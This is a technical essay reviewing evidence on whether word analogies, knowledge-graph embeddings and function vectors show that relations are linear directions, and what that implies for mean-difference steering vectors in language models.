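Word analogies are the best-known evidence that relations are directions. Sceptics accept that vector arithmetic often finds the right word, but argue that it often does so because related words lie close together anyway, or because countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. If steering works the same way, a mean-difference vector for honesty points from the region of the dishonest examples to the region of the honest ones, and need not encode how an assertion relates to a belief.

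### Three similarities in one sum

Most of the disputed evidence comes from word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Papers write an analogy as "a is to a* as b is to b*". In "France is to Paris as China is to Beijing", the offset a* − a is Paris minus France. The parallelogram rule selects the word nearest to b + a* − a, meaning the one whose vector has the highest cosine with it. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

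Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that if every word vector has length 1, the rule picks the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

So the rule looks for a word that resembles China and Paris but not France. This is consistent with the parallelogram, because the two formulas are equivalent and perfectly parallel offsets would make the three similarities add up correctly. But one similarity can outweigh the other two. When Levy and Goldberg asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the rule returned Mosul, another Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. In vectors made from simple counts of neighbouring words, Iraq resembled England slightly more than Mosul did (0.049 against 0.031), since both are countries. But Mosul resembled Baghdad more than Iraq did (0.244 against 0.206), and this larger difference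 gave Mosul the higher total.

Levy and Goldberg also tried using direction alone, choosing the word whose offset from b was most nearly parallel to a* − a, however far the word was from b. Accuracy fell from 54% to 9% on one standard set of questions and from 63% to 15% on another. Given "man is to woman as king is to what?", this method tends to find feminine words that have nothing to do with royalty. On a third set, where the task was only to rank a given list of related word pairs, direction alone beat the full rule by 45% to 38%. The offsets evidently contain some information about the relation, enough to help sort plausible candidates but too little to find the answer in a whole vocabulary.

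### Right answers without the right offset

The usual analogy test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, a rule that most popular accounts leave out. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule and ran the test on 14 categories of question. For questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the word nearest to b + a* − a was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Without the rule, the arithmetic would therefore usually answer "France is to Paris as China is to what?" with "China".

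A person would also rule out the question words, as Linzen acknowledges. The trouble is that ruling them out can solve the problem by itself. Take b = (1, 0) and b* = (0.9, 0.44), which lie about 26 degrees apart. Let the only other candidate be a distractor at (0, 1), and let some other word pair supply the offset (0.1, −0.2). Adding the offset to b gives (1.1, −0.2), which has these cosines with the three candidates:

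| Candidate | Cosine with (1.1, −0.2) |
|---|---|
| b | 0.98 |
| b* | 0.81 |
| Distractor | −0.18 |

With b excluded, b* scores highest by a wide margin, and the test marks it correct. But the supplied offset points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from b to b*, which is (−0.1, 0.44). The cosine between them is −0.97.

Linzen compared the full rule with simpler methods that also excluded the question words. One ignored the offset and always answered with the nearest neighbour of b. It got 70% of plurals right, because the word closest to a singular noun is often its plural, such as "bananas" for "banana". Another subtracted the offset instead of adding it, and still got 45% of plurals right. Success on plurals is therefore poor evidence that the space has a plural direction.

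Plurals were the extreme case. Over the whole test, the full rule scored 0.60 on the same vectors, while choosing the nearest neighbour of b scored 0.24 and a method that used a* and b but ignored a scored 0.31. The offset therefore contributed to the score, but less than the 0.60 alone suggests.

Linzen also ran each question backwards. If a relation is a consistent offset, reversing the question only changes the offset's sign, so accuracy should stay the same. But it fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when the task changed from naming a city's state to naming a state's city. Accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals, which may be a fairer test because each country has one capital, while many cities share a state and their offsets cannot all be equal. Across the 14 categories, the effect of reversal on the full rule correlated at 0.72 with its effect on the nearest-neighbour method,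 which uses no offset.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found the same dependence on exclusion in GloVe. Allowing the question words as answers reduced accuracy on a standard set from 72% to 19% with 300-dimensional vectors and from 46% to 30% with 50-dimensional vectors. The larger vectors, which did best on the usual test, did worse than the smaller ones when question words were allowed. Nearly all the wrongly chosen question words came from the same pair as the correct answer.

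The exclusion rule has also distorted research on social bias. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became a famous example of prejudice in word vectors. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the software could not have answered "computer programmer", because that term was in the question. When they removed the rule, "computer programmer" was the top answer. "Man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gave "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it. Removing the rule also cut accuracy on ordinary analogies from 0.74 to 0.21.

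Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods detect more reliably than analogies do. They object that people who search for a striking analogy tend to find one. In one case they describe, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed a query about racial stereotypes and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the stereotype, by looking through a list of top answers instead of taking only the first. Anyone who picks out memorable examples of steered text runs the same risk.

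### Distance and irregular offsets

If the rule works largely because b* is close to b, it should fail when b* is far from b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested this on a larger and harder collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups: inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", derived words such as "bake" and "baker", facts such as capitals and animal sounds, and relations of meaning such as synonyms and opposites. Accuracy fell steadily as b* got farther from b. b* was among the ten nearest neighbours of b in nearly 40% of the questions that the rule got right, and more than 90 neighbours away in over 40% of the low-accuracy questions.

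Distance does not explain every failure. Rogers and colleagues tested the rule with ten pairs in which the prefix "re-" means doing something again, using each pair to find the corresponding form of "marry". Only "apply is to reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire is to reacquire" led to "fiancée", "appear is to reappear" to "marries", and "discover is to rediscover" to "marrying". Since the distance between "marry" and "remarry" was the same in every test, the ten offsets must have pointed in different directions. The margins were often tiny, and averaging the ten offsets might have helped, as averaging over contrastive pairs is meant to. Still, a single example was usually not enough for the rule to reproduce a relation that any English speaker can apply easily.

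In Rogers and colleagues' tests, a method called LRCos was considerably more accurate than the parallelogram rule, and it did equally well when the question words were allowed as answers. LRCos trains a classifier to recognise the class of possible answers, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and then looks for the word in that class most similar to "king". It does not need neatly matched pairs. It uses only class membership and similarity, which are what the sceptical view says offsets record. LRCos cannot learn a class for synonyms, because answers such as "automobile" for "car" and "serpent" for "snake" do not form one. It also still found distant targets harder than near ones.

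### Concentration and consistency

These results leave two possibilities. Either word vectors have no real regularities, or they have regularities that the usual test measures badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to tell them apart, beginning with the score that the test gives to the correct answer. Write oₐ for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score is the dot product of b + oₐ with b*. Multiplying out gives

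(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · b*

and, because b* = b + o_b, the last term splits again:

(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

The first term is large when b and b* are similar. The second is large when the two offsets are parallel, and only this term measures whether the relation is consistent. The third is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect which one is chosen. In the worked example above, the terms are 0.9, −0.098 and 0.1. The first is so much larger in magnitude than the second that the direction of the offset hardly matters. In word2vec, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was large on average and that the second was almost always smaller, though positive.

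The same algebra explains why b usually wins when the test allows it. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

oₐ · o_b > 1 − b · b*

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o_b, so the supplied offset must move b more than halfway towards b*, measured along the line between them. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5, but typical values are much lower. Schluter, and Rogers and colleagues, had suggested instead that a and a* are often so close that the offset between them is almost zero. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, so the problem is the direction of the offsets.

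It might seem natural to ignore the first term and just measure how parallel the offsets are. Fournier and colleagues call the average cosine between all the offsets of one relation its offset concentration. With N word pairs,

offset concentration = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ)

But parallel offsets can arise without any relation between the members of each pair, as Schluter explained in 2018. Training on nearby words should group "Dane" with "Frenchman" and "Danish" with "French", because the words in each group appear in similar contexts. That alone gives no reason for the offset from "Danish" to "Dane" to equal the offset from "French" to "Frenchman". Swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" would break the analogies between people and languages without changing the average similarity within their group. If the groups were far apart, the offsets from one to the other would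 still point in roughly the same direction.

Fournier and colleagues therefore added a second measure, pairing consistency. They kept the first word of each pair, shuffled the second words so that France might go with Beijing, and computed the offsets again. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than a randomly chosen cosine between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that the true offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones.

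They ran both measures on word2vec and on several sets of word pairs designed to express no relation. In the mismatched sets, the first words came from one relation and the second words from another, like pairing countries at random with animal sounds.

| Measure and word pairs | Inflections | Derived words | Facts | Relations of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
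| Concentration, shuffled within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, mismatched within a group | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, mismatched across groups | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Concentration, random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| Consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

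Only inflections had a higher concentration in the real pairs than in every control. For facts, offsets were more parallel in mismatched pairs than in real ones, and shuffling the real pairs reduced concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170. When random words replaced the first words, concentration was 0.204 because the second words were still clustered. It fell to zero only when both words were random. Pairing consistency was about 0.5 in all the controls, as expected.

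On the stricter measure, the sceptics are nearly right about facts and relations of meaning. True offsets were more parallel than shuffled ones 85% of the time for inflections, but only 56% and 54% of the time for these two groups, where chance is 50%. This is discouraging for steering, because the relation between an assertion and a belief is more like these groups than like plurals. But the figures are averages over many relations, so a few relations could still be quite consistent.

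Fournier and colleagues nonetheless reply to the critics that a bad test does not show that relational structure is absent. Pairing consistency was above chance for all four groups in all six kinds of word vector they examined, though only barely in some. It was highest in Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as on text, with 0.924 for inflections and 0.674 for facts. The usual test had ranked Numberbatch low, so people relying on it had also misjudged which vectors were best. GloVe, in which Liu and colleagues measured their parallelograms, scored 0.860 for inflections and 0.623 for facts.

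The six included vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, which scored only 0.513 for facts and 0.508 for relations of meaning. But these were the fixed vectors that GPT-2 assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. Steering usually acts on middle layers, where the model has combined a word with its context. Results there may be better, as suggested by Feucht and colleagues' success with capitals in Llama-2-7b after they isolated the part of the activation that encodes meaning. A shuffled-pair comparison on such activations would be more informative than either result alone.

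Some theory also supports the view that the regularities are real. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, considered which words appear near "king" and "woman" when those two occur together, and which appear near "man" and "queen" when those two do. They proved that if the two distributions match, the vector for "queen" equals king − man + woman, plus errors that depend on how the words in each pair tend to occur together. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested whether the distributions match in 100 million characters of Wikipedia and found that they do not. For a typical analogy, millions of other word pairs matched more closely than the pair the theory requires.

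The check was limited because only 16% of the word combinations it needed occurred in the text, while Allen and Hospedales had assumed enough text for all of them to occur. But word2vec trained on the same small collection solved analogies about as well as expected, so a correct explanation should have worked there too. The regularities in word vectors are probably real, but without an agreed explanation, nobody can predict which untested relations will have them.

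### Shuffling the pairs behind a steering vector

The shuffled comparison has an awkward consequence for steering. A mean-difference vector is exactly the same whether the contrastive pairs are matched correctly or at random. This follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed to show it. Let σ be any reshuffling of the n negative examples. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻σ(i)) = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

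because the reshuffling changes only the order in which one subtracts the negative activations, and the order does not affect a sum. The formula in *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards various human values, contains no pairs at all, only an average for each side.

For example, suppose the horizontal axis represents topic, with tax at 0 and chess at 4, and the vertical axis represents honesty. The negative examples are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the positive examples are at (0, 2) and (4, 2).

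| Pairing | First difference | Second difference | Mean | Cosine between the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| Shuffled | (−4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | −0.6 |

The correctly paired differences are identical, while the shuffled ones point in largely opposite directions, but both sets have a mean of (0, 2). The steering vector is this mean, which is just the difference between the centres of the two classes. It therefore contains none of the information that the pairing gave about how each honest answer relates to its dishonest counterpart.

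Contrastive pairs help when the researcher is choosing examples. If every question appears once with an honest answer and once with a dishonest one, both sides contain the same mixture of topics, and the topics cancel in the subtraction. If the honest examples had instead come from chess and a third topic with coordinate 8, they would lie at (4, 2) and (8, 2), and the mean-difference vector would be (4, 2). Adding that vector would change the subject at least as much as the honesty. This is a good reason to keep writing matched pairs. But the benefit comes from balancing the two sides, so a researcher who balanced them and then lost all record of the pairing would end up with the same vector.

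Balancing the topics does not remove differences that always accompany the value, as the answer letter can. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates free-form training data with a pair in which one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is unhappy because it is raining. According to the paper, researchers often prefer multiple-choice questions, partly because the two versions are easier to make symmetrical.

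Other methods do depend on the pairing. One uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most. In the example, measuring variation from zero gives the honesty direction (0, 1) for the correct pairs and the topic direction (1, 0) for the shuffled ones. This dependence does not necessarily make a method better. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that even with correct pairs, the direction of greatest variation can differ from the shift between negative and positive examples. The mean difference recovers that shift when it is the same for every pair.

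*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) replaces the original pairs by matching each token's activation in the positive responses with the most similar activation from the negative responses in the same batch. Because an activation reflects both the token and its context, subtracting a close match should remove the token's contribution and leave the difference in context. The same negative activation can be matched with several positive ones, so the average of these differences may not equal the ordinary mean difference. The method also keeps the individual differences for later processing, which preserves information that contrastive activation addition loses by averaging immediately. But the matches are based on closeness in activation space, so the two contexts may not be related in the way a researcher would want.

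### When belonging to the right class is enough

Steering could still work even if the sceptical view is right. Finding a capital is hard for a single vector because each country needs a different answer. Moving a reply from dishonest to honest may be more like finding the female counterpart of "king", where LRCos succeeded by staying close to the original word while changing its class. A steered activation also starts from the new input, so it keeps much of that input's content. If every honest activation lies on one side of a boundary and adding the vector moves an activation across it, it may matter little that the vector doesn't match each dishonest activation to its particular honest counterpart.

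The mean-difference vector can produce the wrong counterpart if different inputs need different changes. Suppose the shuffled pairs in the example were the true ones, so the honest counterpart of (0, 0) was (4, 2) and that of (4, 0) was (0, 2). The mean-difference vector would still be (0, 2). Adding it to (0, 0) would produce (0, 2), which belongs to the honest class but is the counterpart of (4, 0). This might not matter for a cheerful tone, since many cheerful replies would do, but an honest reply has to match what the model believes about the particular question.

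Parallel differences in the training data would not rule this out. Moving the positive examples up to (0, 20) and (4, 20) gives even the shuffled differences a cosine of 0.92, because the gap between the classes is then much wider than the spread within them. So researchers who report that the differences in a steering dataset mostly agree in direction are reporting offset concentration. Comparing their figure with the same figure for shuffled pairs would show how much of it depends on pairing each positive example with its own negative one.

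Steering experiments avoid the worst fault of the analogy test, since they usually compare the steered model with the unsteered one. That comparison serves the same purpose as Linzen's nearest-neighbour method, and steering with a negative coefficient resembles subtracting the offset instead of adding it. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector passed both controls, unlike their sycophancy vector. But in their two-option questions the model only had to choose between supplied answers, much like the word-pair lists on which Levy and Goldberg found that direction alone worked well. A vector could change which answer the model chooses and still be too crude to guide an open-ended reply.

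The sceptical view therefore predicts that steering will get worse as the inputs become less like the contrastive pairs, even when the target value is the same. It also predicts that the vectors for two different values will have much the same effect if their positive examples look alike, perhaps because both sets consist of polite and careful answers.

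## The view that relations need more than one added vector

The sceptical view attributes the failure of steering vectors on relations to what the vectors contain, while the third view attributes it to adding them. Adding a fixed vector makes the same change for all items, but the right change depends on which items stand in the relation. Much of the argument for the third view is algebra that researchers first worked out for databases of facts.

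### What addition rules out

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Because the graphs always have gaps, researchers train a vector for every entity and use the vectors to predict missing facts. In TransE, a method from 2013, every relation is a vector too. As *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) explains, training pushes the vectors towards

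h + r ≈ t

for each true fact. This is the parallelogram rule with a trained offset r.

If the equation held exactly, the vector for marriage would be zero. When Anna is married to Ben, Ben is also married to Anna, so a + r = b and b + r = a. Together these give 2r = 0, so Anna and Ben have the same vector. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* (2019) lists this among six known limitations of such methods. The same problem arises with transitive relations. If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then Anna is older than Carl, so c equals both a + 2r and a + r, and r is again zero.

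Many relations link several heads to one tail. Suppose Anna and Ben, with vectors a and b, are both journalists. If adding a single vector r gives a person's occupation, then a + r and b + r are the same point, so everyone with the same occupation must have the same vector. Likewise, if one added vector links a teacher to thirty pupils, all thirty must share one vector. According to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), relations with several heads or several tails make up a large proportion of those in knowledge graphs. They probably also explain part of the drop in accuracy that Linzen found when he reversed analogy questions.

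Vector sums also don't depend on order. If "mother" and "employer" were each a vector added to Anna's, her mother's employer would have the same vector as her employer's mother. Similarly, if a sentence's representation were just the sum of its words' vectors, "Anna deceives Ben" and "Ben deceives Anna" would have the same representation.

Real systems satisfy the equation only approximately, so these results hold in a weaker form. If every true fact misses by at most a distance ε, adding the two equations for a marriage shows that r can be no longer than ε, and two people with the same occupation must lie within 2ε of each other. TransE therefore represents such relations imprecisely rather than failing completely, and *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* notes that its accuracy is still competitive.

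Honesty is also partly a many-to-one relation. If a model believes that a shop closes at six, it can lie by saying four, five or nine, but the honest answer is the same in each case. Adding a single vector could take every lie exactly to the honest answer only if all the lies had the same activation. Steering doesn't need an exact match, because it only has to produce an activation that later layers turn into "six".

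### Matrices, rotations and roles

Representing each relation as a matrix W, so that Wh ≈ t, solves several of these problems. A matrix can send different heads to the same tail, and it can swap two entities and swap them back. The order in which two matrices are applied usually matters, so "mother's employer" and "employer's mother" can differ. The linear relational maps found in language models are matrices of this kind with a constant added. But a matrix still gives only one result for each head, so a teacher's thirty pupils would still share one vector, as would Ben and Carl, who are both younger than Anna. Matrices are also harder to learn because they contain many more numbers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector has 4,096 numbers and a matrix has nearly 17 million.

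A rotation needs far fewer parameters than a full matrix. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) treats each entity's vector as a list of points in separate planes, and a relation rotates the point in each plane by an angle specific to that plane. Marriage is symmetric, so applying it twice must lead back to the start. It can therefore be a half turn in some planes and no turn in the others. Different symmetric relations can use half turns in different planes, whereas as added vectors they would all have to be zero. However, a rotation never moves two different points to the same place, and two rotations in a plane give the same result in either order.

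| Relation | One added vector | Rotation in planes | Any matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, such as "married to" | Only if the vector is zero | Yes | Yes |
| Many-to-one, such as a person's occupation | Only if the people are identical | Only if the people are identical | Yes |
| Chains where order matters, such as "mother's employer" | No | No | Yes |

Later methods fixed the problem of order. *3D Rotation and Translation for Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) uses three-dimensional rotations because their result depends on the order in which they are applied. For example, turning a book forwards and then sideways leaves it in a different position from turning it sideways and then forwards. Many of the methods in the survey *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) combine operations, and one shifts, rotates and stretches each vector.

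*STaR* (2022) combines a restricted kind of matrix R with an added vector τ. Leaving out a constant, it scores each candidate fact by

score = hᵀRt + τᵀt

The term with τ does not include the head h, so it measures only how well a candidate t fits the relation. This is enough to distinguish "father's wife" from "wife's father", because the first must be a woman and the second a man. So when a relation uses both a matrix and a vector, the vector selects the class of possible answers, which is what the sceptics say offsets do.

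None of these methods represents a whole sentence such as "Anna deceives Ben". For that, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products in 1990. Every role has a vector and so does every filler, meaning the item in that role. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. The sentence is the sum of its bound pairs:

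S = a ⊗ d + b ⊗ v

Here d and v are the vectors for the roles of deceiver and victim, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. If d = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the table has Anna's vector in its first column and Ben's in its second. "Ben deceives Anna" swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different tables.

To turn one sentence into the other by addition, one must add

(b − a) ⊗ (d − v)

Reversing who deceived whom takes a different vector for Anna and Ben than for Carl and Dora, so no fixed vector works for every pair, but a fixed matrix that swaps the columns does.

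Language models partly avoid the difficulty because they keep a separate activation for each token. Qin and colleagues' role-swap vector transferred to new names, but who filled which role still determined where they had to add the vector and where they had to subtract it.

### A vector that triggers a computation

These limits apply to a vector that has to be the relation. A vector could instead select a relation that later layers then compute. A toy network shows how. Let an activation hold two numbers, with x for a word's place on a scale from small (−1) to big (1) and c for the task. Write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, a common operation in neural networks. Four such units can compute

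output = [x − c]₊ − [−x − c]₊ + [−x − 1 + c]₊ − [x − 1 + c]₊

The output is x when c = 0 and −x when c = 1. Adding the fixed vector (0, 1) to an activation with c = 0 therefore turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", although the vector contains nothing about size.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something similar in real models. They used prompts that list word pairs, such as "new: old" and "short: long", and end with a single word whose pair the model has to complete. Models can often infer the task from such examples, which is called in-context learning. A function vector, which is taken from attention heads, makes the model perform the task without the examples.

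1. Run the model on many lists for one task and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers within the lists, so that the examples no longer show a consistent relation, and run the model again.
3. During that run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat for every head and several tasks, keep the heads with the largest average effect (ten in GPT-J), and add up their averages for the task in question.

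They then added the vector at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words the model gets right when shown ten examples. A vector made by averaging the whole activation, which is closer to how researchers usually build steering vectors, gave only 9.5% accuracy in GPT-J. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

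Antonyms are the most important case here because the relation is symmetric, so adding a fixed offset between word meanings could not produce them. Yet a single function vector gave the right antonym for 48.2% of test words. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. They also tested whether it might just make certain output words more likely. A substitute vector that promoted the same top 100 words scored 4.8%, and one that matched the original's effect across the whole vocabulary scored 39.6%.

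Their other argument is that function vectors have almost no effect in late layers, where an ordinary offset should still work. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) weakens this argument. It trains task vectors directly and finds that the rest of the network processes them largely linearly. The network rotates vectors added early towards directions that matter for the task, and mostly stretches vectors added late. A function vector added near the end may therefore fail because it misses the rotation, without any nonlinear computation being involved. The antonym argument does not depend on layers, so it still stands.

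### Where a single trigger falls short

A trigger can only select an operation that the later layers can perform with it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a single task vector can express only a very limited family of maps, which excludes most tasks that run in both directions. In tests, Llama-7B often managed such tasks when given examples in the prompt, but with task vectors it scored about 50%, which is chance. When asked to switch a letter's case, it produced the right letter with task vectors but did not reliably get the case right. The theory makes an exception for turning x into −x, and antonyms may be close enough to that for Todd and colleagues' result to fit the theory.

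*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how examples in a prompt change the activation and finds that the change varies with the word in question, so no fixed vector can reproduce it. Computing the vector from the input solves this, and a small nonlinear network improves the results further.

Negation is a harder test of relations than antonyms because "not" applies to a particular part of a sentence. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) built function vectors for finding the negative word and for finding the words it applies to. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on cases that each model got right when given ten examples. The vectors for finding the negative word recovered about 90% of those answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for finding the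 words it applies to recovered between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the format. Part of the gap may come from the longer answers, since most of these formats required several tokens.

Combining function vectors extends what addition can do. Todd and colleagues made a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

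It scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from that task and 32% for GPT-J with ten examples. The same method scored only 6% for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J with ten examples scored 45%. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) combined 118 function vectors and improved performance on hard analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for relations in pictures, including relations not used in training. But Kang and colleagues calculate new weights for each analogy from its first word pair, so the vector they add depends on the input even though the 118 vectors are fixed.

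A function vector can also trigger the wrong relation without the usual checks showing it. *The imposters among us*, a forum post about a small Llama model, describes vectors meant to move a given number of months through the calendar. When the examples covered only September to December, the vector made the model answer with a month next to the one in the question 95% of the time, whatever the intended shift. Vectors extracted from different prompts were still almost identical (a cosine of 0.99), and adding the vector still tripled average accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26, because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. With examples from all twelve months, correct answers outnumbered neighbours. This is one experiment on one model, but it shows how examples that are too alike can produce a vector for a simpler relation.

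### Function vectors and concept vectors

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked when the layout of the prompt changed, but their six test tasks all asked for a free-form answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, added multiple-choice questions. In two Llama 3.1 models, the function vectors for antonyms were similar in English and French, and so were the vectors for naming a word's category in English and Spanish. The vectors for the multiple-choice versions formed a separate group, in which those for antonyms and categories were similar to each other.

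In a broader follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including antonyms, causes and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. A relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice prompts, about as different as two random vectors. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give written instructions, and also found different representations of the same task.

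To look for something more stable, Opiełka and colleagues chose attention heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

1. Take 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in all, and record one head's output at the last token of each.
2. Calculate the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts, which gives about 550,000 numbers.
3. For each pair, write 1 if the prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
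4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. It is high if the head's outputs tend to be alike whenever the relation is the same.
5. Keep the heads with the highest scores and add up their outputs.

A head scores well if it represents "hot is to cold" in English more like "grand is to petit" in French than like "apple is to fruit" in English. The sum in step 5 is a concept vector. This procedure does not test whether a head affects the model's answer, which is the only thing Todd and colleagues' procedure tests.

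The two procedures chose different heads, though from similar layers. Opiełka and colleagues found no overlap among the top five heads in any of the four models, and at most four shared heads among the top 20. Testing heads within a single format might have favoured format-specific ones, so they also inserted outputs recorded in one format into prompts in another. The heads with the largest effects were again mostly function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads. Some of these transfers worked well, with outputs from multiple-choice prompts raising the probability of the right answer in open-ended English by up to 0.23. The outputs of function-vector heads therefore evidently contain information that is useful across formats, even when they point in different directions.

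In the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of a relation, such as antonyms, with examples of translation into French, so the model could continue either way. When the test word was "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama without steering gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and the start of a French translation 49%. The table shows the token whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

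| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model produce the opening bracket of answers such as "(d)", so it had steered the model towards the format of its examples. This illustration uses only one word, but the pattern held more widely. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the test prompts had the same format as the examples, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. In another test, concept vectors built from English prompts led the model to give Spanish antonyms for Spanish words, so they were not simply promoting English vocabulary.

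Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but they can hardly introduce one. In the 2025 experiments, Opiełka and colleagues added each kind of vector to prompts without any examples. Function vectors reached 58% accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 50% in the smaller model, while concept vectors reached 2% and 14%. In its follow-up, the team suggests that concept-vector heads may detect a relation that function-vector heads then carry out, or may just be a backup that the model seldom uses.

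### The missing vectors for "previous" and "next"

For some relations, researchers found no stable representation at all. In their 2025 work, Opiełka and colleagues tested "previous" and "next" in familiar lists, such as days of the week, and in rows of words or letters where the model had to name the item before or after a star. No attention head scored above 0.16 for representing the two relations consistently across these tasks, compared with 0.75 for the best head on antonyms, categories and translation.

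The larger model could nonetheless do the tasks. It got 98% of the familiar lists right and 62% of the rows with a star. It apparently found the next item in different ways in different settings, without a shared representation of "next".

Results on puzzles with rearranged alphabets support the same conclusion. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj", and someone who understands "next" can solve the puzzle in any alphabet whose order they can see. The larger model solved 35% of the puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, 10% after two changes to the alphabet's order, and none after ten. Opiełka and colleagues point out that their method detects only linear representations, so the models might encode "next" in some other way. A steering vector made by averaging would probably miss such a representation too.

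### Having a relation and applying it

A model can also represent a relation correctly and then fail to use it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave three models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model could recall both facts, and removed those it could answer without the first pair. A model that answered wrongly had therefore failed at the analogy, even though it could name the author of *1984*.

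Lee, Song and colleagues inserted activations into other prompts that led the model to describe those activations in words. In the middle and upper layers, the activation at "Jane Austen" usually contained facts about her, whether or not the model then answered correctly. The relation "author of" was much easier to recover when the model answered correctly. Answers often changed when the researchers blocked the last token from attending to "Jane Austen" or "1984", but blocking "Persuasion" made little difference.

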